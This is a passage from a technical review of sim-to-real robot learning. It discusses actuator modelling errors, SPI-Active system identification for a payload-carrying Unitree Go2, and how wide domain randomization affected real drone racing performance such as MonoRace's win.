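They then trained G1 policies with and without the linkage in the armature calculation. Both versions learned equally well in simulation. On the robot, the policies trained with the linkage reliably performed a cartwheel, a table-tennis routine and a climb down from a box, while the others consistently failed at all three. This is direct evidence that athletic motion can expose an armature error that did not show up in simulation. But changing the armature also changed the PD gains, which the real robot used too, so some failures may have come from unsuitable gains. The paper gives no trial counts for this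 comparison, and the team did not try randomizing the armature.

Some errors of this kind don't matter. Atlas's ankle has two motors that jointly control pitch and roll. In a test at 5 hertz, leaving out the coupling between them raised the normalized squared error in roll acceleration from about 0.001 to 0.87. The team still used this simpler model in some training runs because the simulated motion remained similar and a policy could learn to compensate.

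### Jumping with a payload

In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues compared calibration with wider randomization on fast movements. Their method, SPI-Active (described earlier), first records a robot running existing policies and uses CMA-ES to fit the body's mass, centre of mass and inertia, as well as a curve for the torque lost at high effort. It then searches for more informative motions and fits the parameters again.

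The search uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the recorded motion depends on the parameters. If $f_t$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state, $\theta$ the list of parameters and $\sigma$ the size of the noise, then

$$F\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\right]$$

Each diagonal entry of $F^{-1}$ is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the corresponding parameter. SPI-Active minimizes the sum of these entries.

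Energetic motion gives more information about the swinging joint's inertia. The torque depends on inertia through the factor $A(2\pi f)^2$, and information grows with the square of that factor. If amplitude and torque sensor noise were the same at every speed, each reading at 4 hertz would contain 256 times as much information about inertia as one at 1 hertz, and the standard error would be 16 times smaller. The torque error caused by a given inertia error would also be 16 times larger at 4 hertz.

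SPI-Active chooses speeds, body tilts and gaits for a policy that can already walk, because optimizing individual motor commands could make a legged robot move erratically. It also penalizes falls. The chosen sequences were faster than the original recordings and more often used pronking, a gait in which all four legs push off together.

The team tested the method on a Unitree Go2 carrying 4.7 kg, about a third of its own weight. The robot had to jump 0.85 metres forward, jump while turning 135 degrees, follow a circle and tilt its body on command. It received no feedback about its position in the room. The table gives the error on the real robot relative to that of a policy trained on the manufacturer's model with the payload added.

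| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Circle | Body tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's model plus payload | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same model, wider randomization | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Fitted to the first recordings | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Fitted again to informative motions | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The paper's headline improvement of 42 to 63 percent covers the two jumps and the circle. The improvement for body tilt was 27 percent. On the G1 humanoid, the team used only the first stage. This reduced velocity-tracking error by 13 percent, while wider randomization increased it by 10 percent. The Go2 also weaved between poles at high speed, but the paper gives no scores for this.

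Every policy in the table was trained with some randomization, which makes the comparison fairer than one with an unrandomized model. Wider randomization hurt most in the jumps, where the robot pushes hardest. However, its ranges were not well chosen, because they moved the centre of mass by up to 20 centimetres in each direction when the fitted centre of mass was less than 2 centimetres from the default along each axis.

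The randomized simulator also had no torque-loss curve. SPI-Active models the loss as

$$\tau_{\text{motor}}=\kappa\tanh\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{PD}}}{\kappa}\right)$$

with a separate $\kappa$ for the hip, thigh and calf motors. At $\kappa=25$, close to the fitted value for the thigh, a request for 5 newton-metres delivers 4.9 and a request for 25 delivers only 19. The ranges for mass and inertia contain nothing that behaves like this.

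The form of the correction mattered as well as its size. In a separate test, using a separate curve for each motor cut the forward-jump error by 45 percent compared with ideal motors, while using one curve for all motors cut it by 26 percent. Scaling every torque by the same fraction raised the error by 30 percent, probably because it changes gentle movements as much as hard ones.

Some of the fitted values are physically inaccurate. The estimated mass rose by only 2.4 kg under the 4.7 kg payload, and two of the body's inertias rose by more than the payload can explain. The team suspects overfitting or recordings that did not separate these parameters well. The robot still jumped better with these policies, so the fit seems to have captured the parameters' combined effect more accurately than their individual values.

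### Drone racing with wide randomization

The best evidence that a fast robot can manage with a rough model comes from drones. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the quadrotor that beat three human world champions to win a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It flew at up to 100 kilometres per hour, with a policy that commanded the motors directly. The team fitted a nominal model to flight data, then trained policies with much wider randomization than the 10 percent that worked best in Ferede's earlier experiment.

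Each policy is named for its best time over the two-lap course, in whole seconds. M23, the most reliable, trained with 50 percent randomization of nearly every parameter and completed 88 percent of its 43 flights. M17 trained with 40 percent randomization of most parameters and finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds. M16, the fastest policy at 16.56 seconds, trained with only 15 to 20 percent randomization of thrust, some drag terms and maximum rotor speed, and about 45 percent for most other parameters.

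A drone trained with wide randomization could therefore win, and narrowing the ranges for a few important parameters came with a gain of less than a second. It is impossible to tell how much of that gain came from the narrower ranges, because M16 continued from M17's training with a different reward, camera angle and starting position. During the drone's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the nominal model, sometimes by more than 30 percent, but it still finished. Bahnam and colleagues take this as evidence that heavy randomization can cover unmodelled effects.

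A drone may be an easier case than a legged robot. It has no gearboxes that stick and no feet that hit the ground, so the main errors change how much force or rotation a command produces, and the next command can correct them. A legged robot cannot correct a weak push after its feet have left the ground. MonoRace sent commands 500 times a second, so at 100 kilometres per hour its drone moves less than 6 centimetres between commands, which is small compared with the 1.5-metre width of the gates.

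Racing drones still lose some speed to modelling errors. With 10 percent randomization, Ferede and colleagues' 3-inch drone averaged 8.5 metres per second in simulation and 7.1 in flight. With 30 percent, the averages were 6.9 and 6.4, so wider randomization narrowed the gap between simulation and flight but made the drone slower.

Other recent drone projects stay closer to the measured model. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which drones race each other, uses accurate models but still varies thrust, drag and inertia by 10 percent, mass by 5 percent and delay by up to 40 milliseconds, to allow for complex aerodynamics and differences between drones. *AgilePE* (2026), in which one drone chases another, calibrates each aircraft's response and randomizes only selected properties. It cites the Crazyflie experiments by Chen and colleagues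 as evidence that indiscriminate randomization can make flight worse.

*Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) tested how much randomization was still useful after calibrating the control delay of a drone that flies through narrow gaps. Training already included random forces and random changes in how strongly the drone responded to commands. Also randomizing the calibrated delay parameters made no significant difference in real flight. The paper attributes this to the delay being short enough for the controller to correct its effects within the next few commands.
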